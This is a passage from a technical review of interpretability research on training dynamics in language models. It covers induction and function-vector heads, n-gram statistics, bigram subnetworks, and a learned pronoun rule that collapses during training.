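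Heads can keep their function as training continues, at least over short periods. Xu also examined a model with 124 million weights whose training data switched from one collection of English web text to another. The same five heads passed the induction screen before the switch and after about half a billion more tokens. But the two collections are similar, and the extra training was brief compared with the hundreds of billions of tokens over which the larger models' heads changed.

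### From induction heads to function-vector heads

Some induction heads may change into a more abstract kind of head, which appears to carry a representation of the task itself, called a function vector. Given the prompt "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt", an induction head can't supply "Cairo", because the word isn't in the prompt. But adding the average output of function vector heads to the residual stream can make a model name capitals even when the prompt has no useful examples.

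Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared these heads with induction heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion weights. Their induction score is a head's attention to the token after the earlier occurrence, in a random sequence of 50 tokens that appears twice. To get the function-vector score, they average a head's output over many prompts for a task. They then shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer shows what the task is, and put the average in place of the head's output. The score is

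$$S=f(\tilde p\mid a:=\bar a)[y]-f(\tilde p)[y],$$

where $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt, $\bar a$ is the average output of head $a$, and $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the model's output for the correct answer $y$. A high score means that the head alone can restore much of the missing information about the task.

Yin and Steinhardt followed individual heads through eight checkpoints in each of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the strongest function-vector heads had first scored about as high on induction as the specialised induction heads. Their induction scores then gradually fell while their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the opposite direction.

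This asymmetry is less informative than it seems because the timing makes the reverse change unlikely. Most induction heads form long before any head has a high function-vector score, so only an induction head that formed late could have been a function-vector head first. The score also depends on whether the model can do the tasks, and small or barely trained models mostly can't.

The ablations show that induction heads and function-vector heads have different functions at the end of training. With the top induction heads removed but the top 2% of function-vector heads spared, models with more than a billion weights did about as well on few-shot tasks as they did with random heads removed. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top 2% of induction heads reduced performance much more. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by the difference in loss between the 50th and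 500th tokens, and induction heads mattered more for this measure in all but the smallest models. A head that changes from one kind to the other should therefore affect different predictions afterwards.

Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a stepping stone to the function-vector mechanism. They also consider a second explanation, that the heads may combine induction with something else, which makes their attention more varied and lowers their induction scores. They point out as evidence against it that removing function-vector heads without significant induction scores still does a lot of damage. But the test excluded only the top 2% of heads by induction score, and function-vector heads typically rank around the 90th to 95th percentile. Many of the heads they removed may still have been doing some induction, so the second explanation remains possible.

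If function-vector heads need strong induction heads to form first, preventing induction heads from forming should also prevent function-vector heads. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) came close to testing this in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. They trained a model with a billion weights as usual, and another whose loss left out every token that completes a repeated pair. This removed 31.7% of the training signal, including most of the signal that rewards induction.

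At step 5,000, the ordinary model completed repeated random sequences 93.7% of the time, and the altered model only 13.3%. Leaving out the same number of tokens at random gave 93.5%, so the choice of tokens caused the drop. (Xu's Pythia 1B managed only about 4% on random tokens, probably because a single token matched the earlier text there, instead of a run of 24.)

Function-vector heads still developed in the altered model, and they still mattered for tasks whose answers aren't in the prompt. On 34 such tasks, the altered model averaged 19.5% and the ordinary one 20.6%. When Şahin and colleagues also excluded examples with the same answer as the question, the altered model did better, at 22.1% compared with 15.1%. Strong induction heads therefore don't seem necessary for function-vector heads to develop. Weak induction might still be necessary, since the altered model did develop some induction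 heads. Heads that have learned induction could also still be easy for training to convert into function-vector heads.

### Heads that survive a reset

Induction heads can also be surprisingly persistent. Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, trained a 12-layer model with 144 heads on English text. They then replaced its tokenizer, embedding and output matrix, and retrained it on other English text. The new embeddings had no relation to the old ones, so the model could carry over knowledge about particular tokens only if that knowledge didn't depend on the old embeddings.

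Retraining with three random seeds produced induction heads in nearly the same places each time, with an average overlap of 0.83 between runs. The three heads common to all runs were the original model's induction heads. When all three runs instead started from one set of random weights, the induction heads formed in 12 different places with no overlap.

The previous-token heads overlapped less, at 0.44. Two were common to all three runs, but individual runs also added others. So the original previous-token heads largely survived, and the lower overlap mostly comes from new heads with the same attention pattern.

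The surviving circuit was also useful. After training on 30 million words, a random model that started with copies of the first layer, two previous-token heads and four induction heads got 79% of the benefit of starting from the whole trained model. With six random heads instead of the chosen six, it got 37%.

In the same study, three current-token heads in the first layer, which attend mostly to their own position, together supply 97% of the first MLP layer's input. One of these heads directly supplies 18% of an induction head's query, and the MLP layer supplies another 51%. When Fittschen and colleagues switched off all attention in the first layer, the induction head's score fell from 0.70 to 0.22, while the main previous-token head was unaffected.

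In this model, current-token heads help prepare the induction heads' queries. This is one possible role for head 0:5 in the two-layer model, although that model has no MLP layers and handles position differently.

The persistence is consistent with the turnover in Xu's models, because the retraining was far shorter. The longest of these overlap tests used about 140 million tokens, whereas OLMoE trained for another five trillion after its first public checkpoint. The same induction rule also still helped predict the new data. Training may well rebuild that rule most easily in an existing circuit, even if the circuit's heads would change much later on.

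### Why turnover is not displacement

A change in a head's function is not enough to show that n-grams have been displaced. A study would also have to identify n-grams that the head once helped to predict, and find that it contributed less to predicting them as its new function grew.

None of these studies shows new work displacing a stored phrase in a head. In Xu's models, heads lose induction, which is a general rule rather than a stored phrase, and the heads that become sinks don't obviously take on new work that could displace it. The function-vector result looks more like one function replacing another in the same head, but the earlier function is again induction. In the study by Tigges and colleagues, other heads took over and task performance was maintained.

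One of Xu's induction heads may have done something else first. Xu tracked the effective number of directions in which each head's output varied across the synthetic sequences. For head 4:4 in Pythia, this number jumped from 2.6 to 27 by about half a billion tokens, when the head's selectivity for B was only 0.2. The head was therefore responding to the content of the text well before it became an induction head, by about 6 billion tokens.

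Head 4:4 may have been helping with n-grams or just attending to nearby tokens. Ablating it on ordinary text after half a billion training tokens, and again after 6 billion, would show which predictions it supported before induction and whether it later stopped supporting them.

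## Whether larger language models lose simple statistics

Researchers usually test whether larger models keep simple patterns by comparing the models' predictions with n-gram frequencies at many checkpoints. This shows whether the predictions move away from those frequencies, but not whether the model has lost them. As with the two-layer model's bigram score, the predictions can move away just because the model uses more of the context.

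### Why better predictions leave the n-gram table

Researchers build an n-gram table by counting every run of $n$ tokens in the training text and calculating how often each token follows each run of $n-1$ tokens.

Suppose a model starts from the bigram table and adds a correction for the rest of the context. After "of", the table might give "Commerce" a probability of 0.001. After "Chamber of", the correction might raise this to 0.9. The prediction now differs greatly from the table's, but the model still has the table and will fall back on it when the rest of the context doesn't help.

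For a well-calibrated model, one whose probabilities match the actual frequencies, the average distance from the table follows from the losses alone. If $P$ stands for the model's predictions and $q$ for the table's,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(P\,\|\,q)\big]=\text{loss of }q-\text{loss of }P.$$

When a calibrated model's loss falls further below the bigram table's, its distance from the table therefore grows by the same amount. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope and colleagues, 2024) reports that a bigram table has a loss of about 2.04 bits per byte on the Pile. A calibrated model with a loss of 1.04 would be about 1 bit per byte away from that table, whatever its weights contain.

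### Text made only of n-grams

Belrose and colleagues tested Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion weights on text in which only simple statistics could help with prediction. They counted single tokens and pairs of adjacent tokens (bigrams) in the Pile, then generated sequences of 2,049 tokens from the counts. In the bigram sequences, each token depends only on the one before it, so the bigram table is the best possible predictor and a model that relies on longer patterns will do worse.

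The loss on both kinds of sequence fell to a low point between steps 64 and 256, rose until about step 1,000, and then fell again. The low point came earlier for single tokens than for pairs. Changing the random seed made very little difference. On sequences generated from 3-grams and 4-grams the loss never rose, though for 3-grams it levelled off at about the same time.

The rise in loss after step 256 doesn't show that the models forgot anything, since they were learning to use context that these sequences lack. The second fall in loss seems to come from in-context learning. Early in training, the 12-billion-parameter model's loss was the same at every position in a sequence. Later in training, its loss declined along the sequence, as if the model were using earlier tokens to identify the kind of text. For bigram text, this decline began after step 8,000.

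In the smaller models, the loss eventually rose again. Belrose and colleagues speculate that more sophisticated features had displaced the early n-gram statistics, and that larger models have enough capacity to keep both. But the smaller models may instead have been worse at recognising that the text was artificial. Loss on the second token of a bigram sequence could help test these explanations, because the sequence is indistinguishable from real text up to that point. If a small model's loss on that token rose late in training, that would mean its bigram predictions had become worse.

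### The same order in other models

In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) compared 1,418 checkpoints with n-gram tables for $n$ from 1 to 5. The checkpoints came from Pythia, versions of GPT-2, and small Mamba and RWKV models, which aren't transformers. They tested the models on ordinary sentences that none of them had seen.

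In every type of model, the correlation between predictions and unigram probabilities peaked first, then the correlation with bigram probabilities, and so on for longer n-grams. As the predictions moved towards longer n-grams, they moved away from shorter ones, and this shift away was greater in larger models.

This need not contradict the idea that larger models retain simple statistics better, because the two studies measured different things. On ordinary text, a larger model gains more by departing from the bigram table, while on bigram text it does well if it can still use the table or can infer the statistics from the sequence.

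Michaelov and colleagues also predicted each model's log-probabilities from three quantities: a word's overall frequency, its 5-gram probability, and its similarity in meaning to the preceding words. Together these explained up to 98% of the variation early in training and, after the first steps, always at least half, even in the largest models. At the end of training, the models still gave frequent words higher probabilities than the 5-gram probabilities would suggest, so they apparently still relied on unigram statistics.

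This last result is only suggestive. Most five-word sequences are rare, so their estimated probabilities are noisy. A regression will shift some weight from a noisy quantity to a related one that is easier to measure, so even a perfect model might appear to rely on word frequency in this test.

### Bigram subnetworks

A more direct approach is to look for the bigrams in the weights. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, searched trained Pythia and GPT-2 models for a small set of weights that predicts bigrams when every other weight is zero. The search leaves the weights themselves unchanged and learns only a mask $M$, which keeps some and deletes the rest. It minimises

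$$\text{cross-entropy}(q,\ \text{masked model})+\rho\,\frac{\lVert M\rVert_1}{|M|},$$

where $q$ is the bigram table and $\rho$ sets the penalty for keeping weights. The embedding, the unembedding and the normalisation weights always stay.

In Pythia 1B, a subnetwork of about 1.4 million weights, or 0.17% of those the search could choose from, was enough to produce losses on individual tokens that correlated with the bigram table's at 0.959. Allowing more weights improved the match until the subnetwork had about 10 million, roughly the same number for models of every size. At all checkpoints, the first MLP layer held more of the subnetwork than any other layer.

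Deleting the subnetwork from the full model did about as much damage as deleting a slightly larger set of weights chosen to preserve the model's own predictions. The model's text became incoherent and repeated a single frequent token. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen weights from the same parts of the network had almost no effect.

How much does it prove that such a subnetwork exists? A search over hundreds of millions of weights might be able to build a bigram predictor from almost anything. Chang and Bergen checked this with no penalty for keeping weights, which typically left about half of them in place:

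| Version of Pythia 1B | Correlation with bigram losses |
|---|---|
| Full trained model | 0.632 |
| Best subnetwork of the trained model | 0.987 |
| Best subnetwork of a random model | 0.896 |
| Best subnetwork of a random model with trained embeddings | 0.986 |
| Trained embeddings with no subnetwork | 0.628 |

Random weights worked as well as trained ones when the model had trained embeddings. So when the search may keep half the weights, its success is weak evidence of what training stored in them. The small subnetworks are better evidence, but they would be more convincing if the same search had failed to find equally small ones in the random model with trained embeddings.

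The ablations show that the chosen weights are important, but not that their function in the full model is to predict bigrams. Everything later in the network depends on the first MLP layer, so damaging it could make the text incoherent for many reasons. Chang and Bergen don't claim that the full model makes a bigram prediction internally and then corrects it.

The subnetworks of Pythia 1B matched the bigram table best at around step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model's predictions were closest to it. The model therefore seems to have kept learning bigrams after its predictions had started to move away from them.

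After step 4,000, a subnetwork needed more weights to do equally well. With 500,000 weights, the estimated correlation fell from 0.949 to 0.919 by the end of training. Chang and Bergen suggest that training had partly reused the bigram weights for more nuanced predictions. If so, this is the closest parallel in a larger model to displacement in the two-layer model. However, the drop is small, and a slightly larger subnetwork still captured the information.

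### A learned rule that gives way to a common word

Models can also lose a contextual rule while a simpler pattern survives. In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) trained four-layer transformers with 11.5 million weights and tested whether a name determined which pronoun they predicted next. After "Sue cried because", a model should give "she" a higher probability than "he", although "he" is more common in the training text overall.

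In one run on web text, the model answered 94% of the test items correctly by step 925, but almost none by step 3,500. The training data was unchanged and still contained examples of the rule. Throughout, the model did well on sentences such as "Tom cried because", where the rule and the more common pronoun agree. The paper calls this natural ungrokking, after "grokking", in which a model suddenly generalises long after it has fitted its training data.

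The rule survived in all nine runs on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories where the rule is very common, and in none of the nine runs on web text. Changing the amount of training data affected how far accuracy fell but not whether the rule survived. Li and Sreedhar conclude that survival depends on support frequency, which is how often examples of the rule appear in the training text.

Two collections of text differ in many other ways, so they also edited the data. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes, such experiments would give the strongest evidence about the effects of data statistics, but their cost makes them uncommon at realistic scales. The main measure here is the average of $\log p(\text{she})-\log p(\text{he})$ after a girl's name:

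| Training text | Supporting cases per contrary case | Final margin |
|---|---|---|
| TinyStories, unedited | 7.9 | +3.68 |
| TinyStories, 43.7% of "she" changed to "he" after girls' names | 1.04 | +0.27 |
| TinyStories, all changed | 0.02 | −2.99 |
| Web text, unedited | Not measurable with the same count | −0.52 |
| Web text with support added at the TinyStories rate | 3,565, for the added names | +0.16 |

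A margin of 3.68 typically makes "she" about 40 times as likely as "he", and a margin of −2.99 makes "he" about 20 times as likely as "she". The same happened with a second rule, the choice between "a" and "an". As Li and Sreedhar changed more cases of "an" to "a" before vowels, final accuracy fell from 96% to 67%, 49%, 29%, 13% and then zero.

Adding examples that support the pronoun rule didn't bring it back. Even with these examples at three times their rate in TinyStories, no run both recovered the rule and passed the controls. Concentrating the examples before the point where the rule usually collapses also failed. One of those runs reached perfect accuracy while the extra examples continued, then lost the rule when they stopped.

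The editing experiments are good evidence that contradictory examples can destroy a rule, but they don't isolate the effect of rarity, because each changed pronoun both removes a supporting case and adds a contrary one. In the restoration experiment, the added examples used different names from the tests, so the model may have learned which pronoun goes with each new name without learning a rule that covers all girls' names. Testing the model on the added names would show whether this happened.

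The researchers' theory also failed to predict the boundary between survival and collapse. The planned count of supporting examples missed girls' names that the web tokenizer splits up, and the ranking of rules that the theory implied was wrong. A simpler count gave 0.46 supporting cases for each contrary one on web text. That fits the edited runs, where rules began to fail when supporting and contrary cases were nearly equal in number, but the researchers adopted this count only after the first had failed.

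A simple classifier tested whether the rule was still in the network but outweighed by other signals. It used the last layer, at the position where the model predicts the pronoun, to predict whether the name was a girl's or a boy's. At the end of training, it was right about 96% of the time on TinyStories and 56% on web text; guessing would give 50%. On web text, the information had apparently stopped reaching that position, though the classifier could have missed a weak signal, and the model may still have represented the name's gender at the name itself.

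The same rule appeared early in training in every public model tested, from Pythia 70M to Pythia 1.4B and OLMo 1B. It later collapsed in the smaller Pythia models, most severely in the smallest, but not in those with 410 million weights or more.

Li and Sreedhar call the loss "displacement", but in their case a preference for a common word overrides a rule that uses the context. This is the reverse of the displacement proposed for the two-layer model, in which coordination between layers would replace stored phrases. They also didn't find a head that switched from the rule to another function. In the runs that kept the rule, a single last-layer head accounted for most of the preference for "she", but the runs that lost it had no dominant head even at their highest accuracy.

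If a pattern's frequency determines whether a model keeps it, frequency may also partly explain which patterns the model learns first. *Position* (2026), a paper on studying AI through its training, points out that the apparent bias towards simple patterns might be a bias towards common ones. The two are hard to separate in natural text because simple patterns tend to be common.

### Broad categories before narrow ones

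Another experiment seems to reverse the usual order of learning. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, report that transformers learn abstract, global statistics first and local ones later. (They are not the team that studied the two-layer model.)

Their artificial language has four main categories of 40 tokens each, which always appear in the order M, N, P, Q. Some categories are divided into halves and quarters. For example, tokens in the first quarter of P can precede only tokens in the first quarter of Q. Each sequence also has an uninformative token at its beginning or end.

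In 100 small models, the probability at the final Q position concentrated first on the 40 tokens of Q, then on the correct 20, and finally on the correct 10. Early on, the models gave high probabilities to combinations that never occurred in training, but the wrong tokens in these combinations came from other quarters of Q, not from N or P.

"Local" here means a narrower category, not a shorter distance. The P token comes immediately before Q and already determines which ten Q tokens are possible, so a bigram table would contain all three levels. The experiment shows that a model learns such a table from coarse to fine, but it can't show whether bigrams come before longer patterns. The researchers also rearranged M, N and P, which in some versions moved the decisive token further back, and the model still learned the coarse distinctions first.

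The studies thus disagree mostly because they measured different things, but also because their data differ. Within each permitted pattern, every combination of tokens is equally common, so no individual pair stands out. Learning that the next token belongs to Q reduces the loss from about 5.1 nats, for a guess among all 170 tokens, to $\log 40\approx3.7$. Each finer distinction lowers it by only another 0.7. But in natural text, some specific pairs are so common that learning them early helps reduce the loss.

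The models were also tiny, with one layer, one head and four numbers to represent each token, which makes fine distinctions hard to store. The two-layer model of natural text began by doing something much like assembling pieces of words, so Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott go too far when they infer that language models can't begin that way.

### Where feed-forward layers could store simple patterns

The two-layer model has no MLP (feed-forward) layers, so it has to store most patterns beyond bigrams in its attention heads. Larger models can also store them in their MLP layers.

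Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, worked out where simple statistics first enter an attention-only transformer that starts with very small weights. After $s$ steps at learning rate $\eta$, the main terms grow roughly as follows:

- The output matrix grows as $s\eta$ and contains bigram statistics.
- The value matrices grow as $(s\eta)^2/2$ and combine bigrams with statistics about which tokens occur in the same context.
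- The attention matrices grow as $(s\eta)^4/8$ and depend on both kinds of statistics.

When $s\eta=0.02$, these factors are 0.02, 0.0002 and 0.00000002. The model learns bigrams first because the direct path can use them before attention has learned to favor particular tokens.

In Pythia 1.4B, which has MLP layers, the representations of tokens also resembled the predicted features early in training. Removing the MLP's contribution noticeably changed this resemblance only in the first layer, which is consistent with the location of the bigram subnetworks. The resemblance faded as training continued, starting in the earlier layers. This again doesn't prove that anything was lost, because if a matrix keeps a component of size 1 and gains an unrelated one of size 2, its cosine similarity to the original falls from 1 to 0.45.

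Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, tested more directly whether feed-forward layers take over simple patterns. In their task, a particular trigger token comes before a target token half the time, and before a generic token the other half. The generic token is always the same, but the target changes from sequence to sequence. The model has to predict what comes after the last trigger, so it needs both a stored bigram and a way to find the target in the context.

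A two-layer transformer with feed-forward layers learned the generic token first and stored it mainly in the second feed-forward layer. Its attention then learned to find the target and ignore the generic token. When the researchers removed the second feed-forward layer, the model gave the target a probability of about 0.98. In a model with no feed-forward layers, the value matrix of an attention head stored the association with the generic token, along with what the head needed to copy the target.

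Such associations can still compete with better answers in a trained model. Given "Madrid is located in", Pythia 1B assigned a probability of 0.499 to "the" and 0.079 to "Spain". Chen and colleagues then replaced a weight matrix with a simpler approximation, using a method that usually targets feed-forward layers. The probability of "the" fell to 0.027, and that of "Spain" rose to 0.300. The original model had evidently kept a strong bias toward the generic word.

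Feed-forward layers could especially help previous-token heads, because completing "Chamber of Commerce" and supporting induction would no longer require different outputs. If a feed-forward layer follows the head, the head only has to copy the identity of "Chamber" to the position of "of", which an induction head also requires. The feed-forward layer can then read both words and raise the probability of "Commerce" only when they occur together. This is an inference from how the parts work, but Chen and colleagues also note that position-based heads could let feed-forward layers learn n-grams longer than bigrams.

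Feed-forward layers may only partly relieve attention heads of storing simple statistics. By the end of training, 17.9% of the bigram subnetwork in Pythia 1B was in attention layers, mostly in the matrices that determine what heads write. Researchers could test how much feed-forward layers help by adding them to the two-layer language model and training it again on the same data. If the heads had less need to store phrases, ablating the heads that later become previous-token heads, before the induction circuit forms, should harm n-gram predictions less, and fewer phrases should later move between heads.
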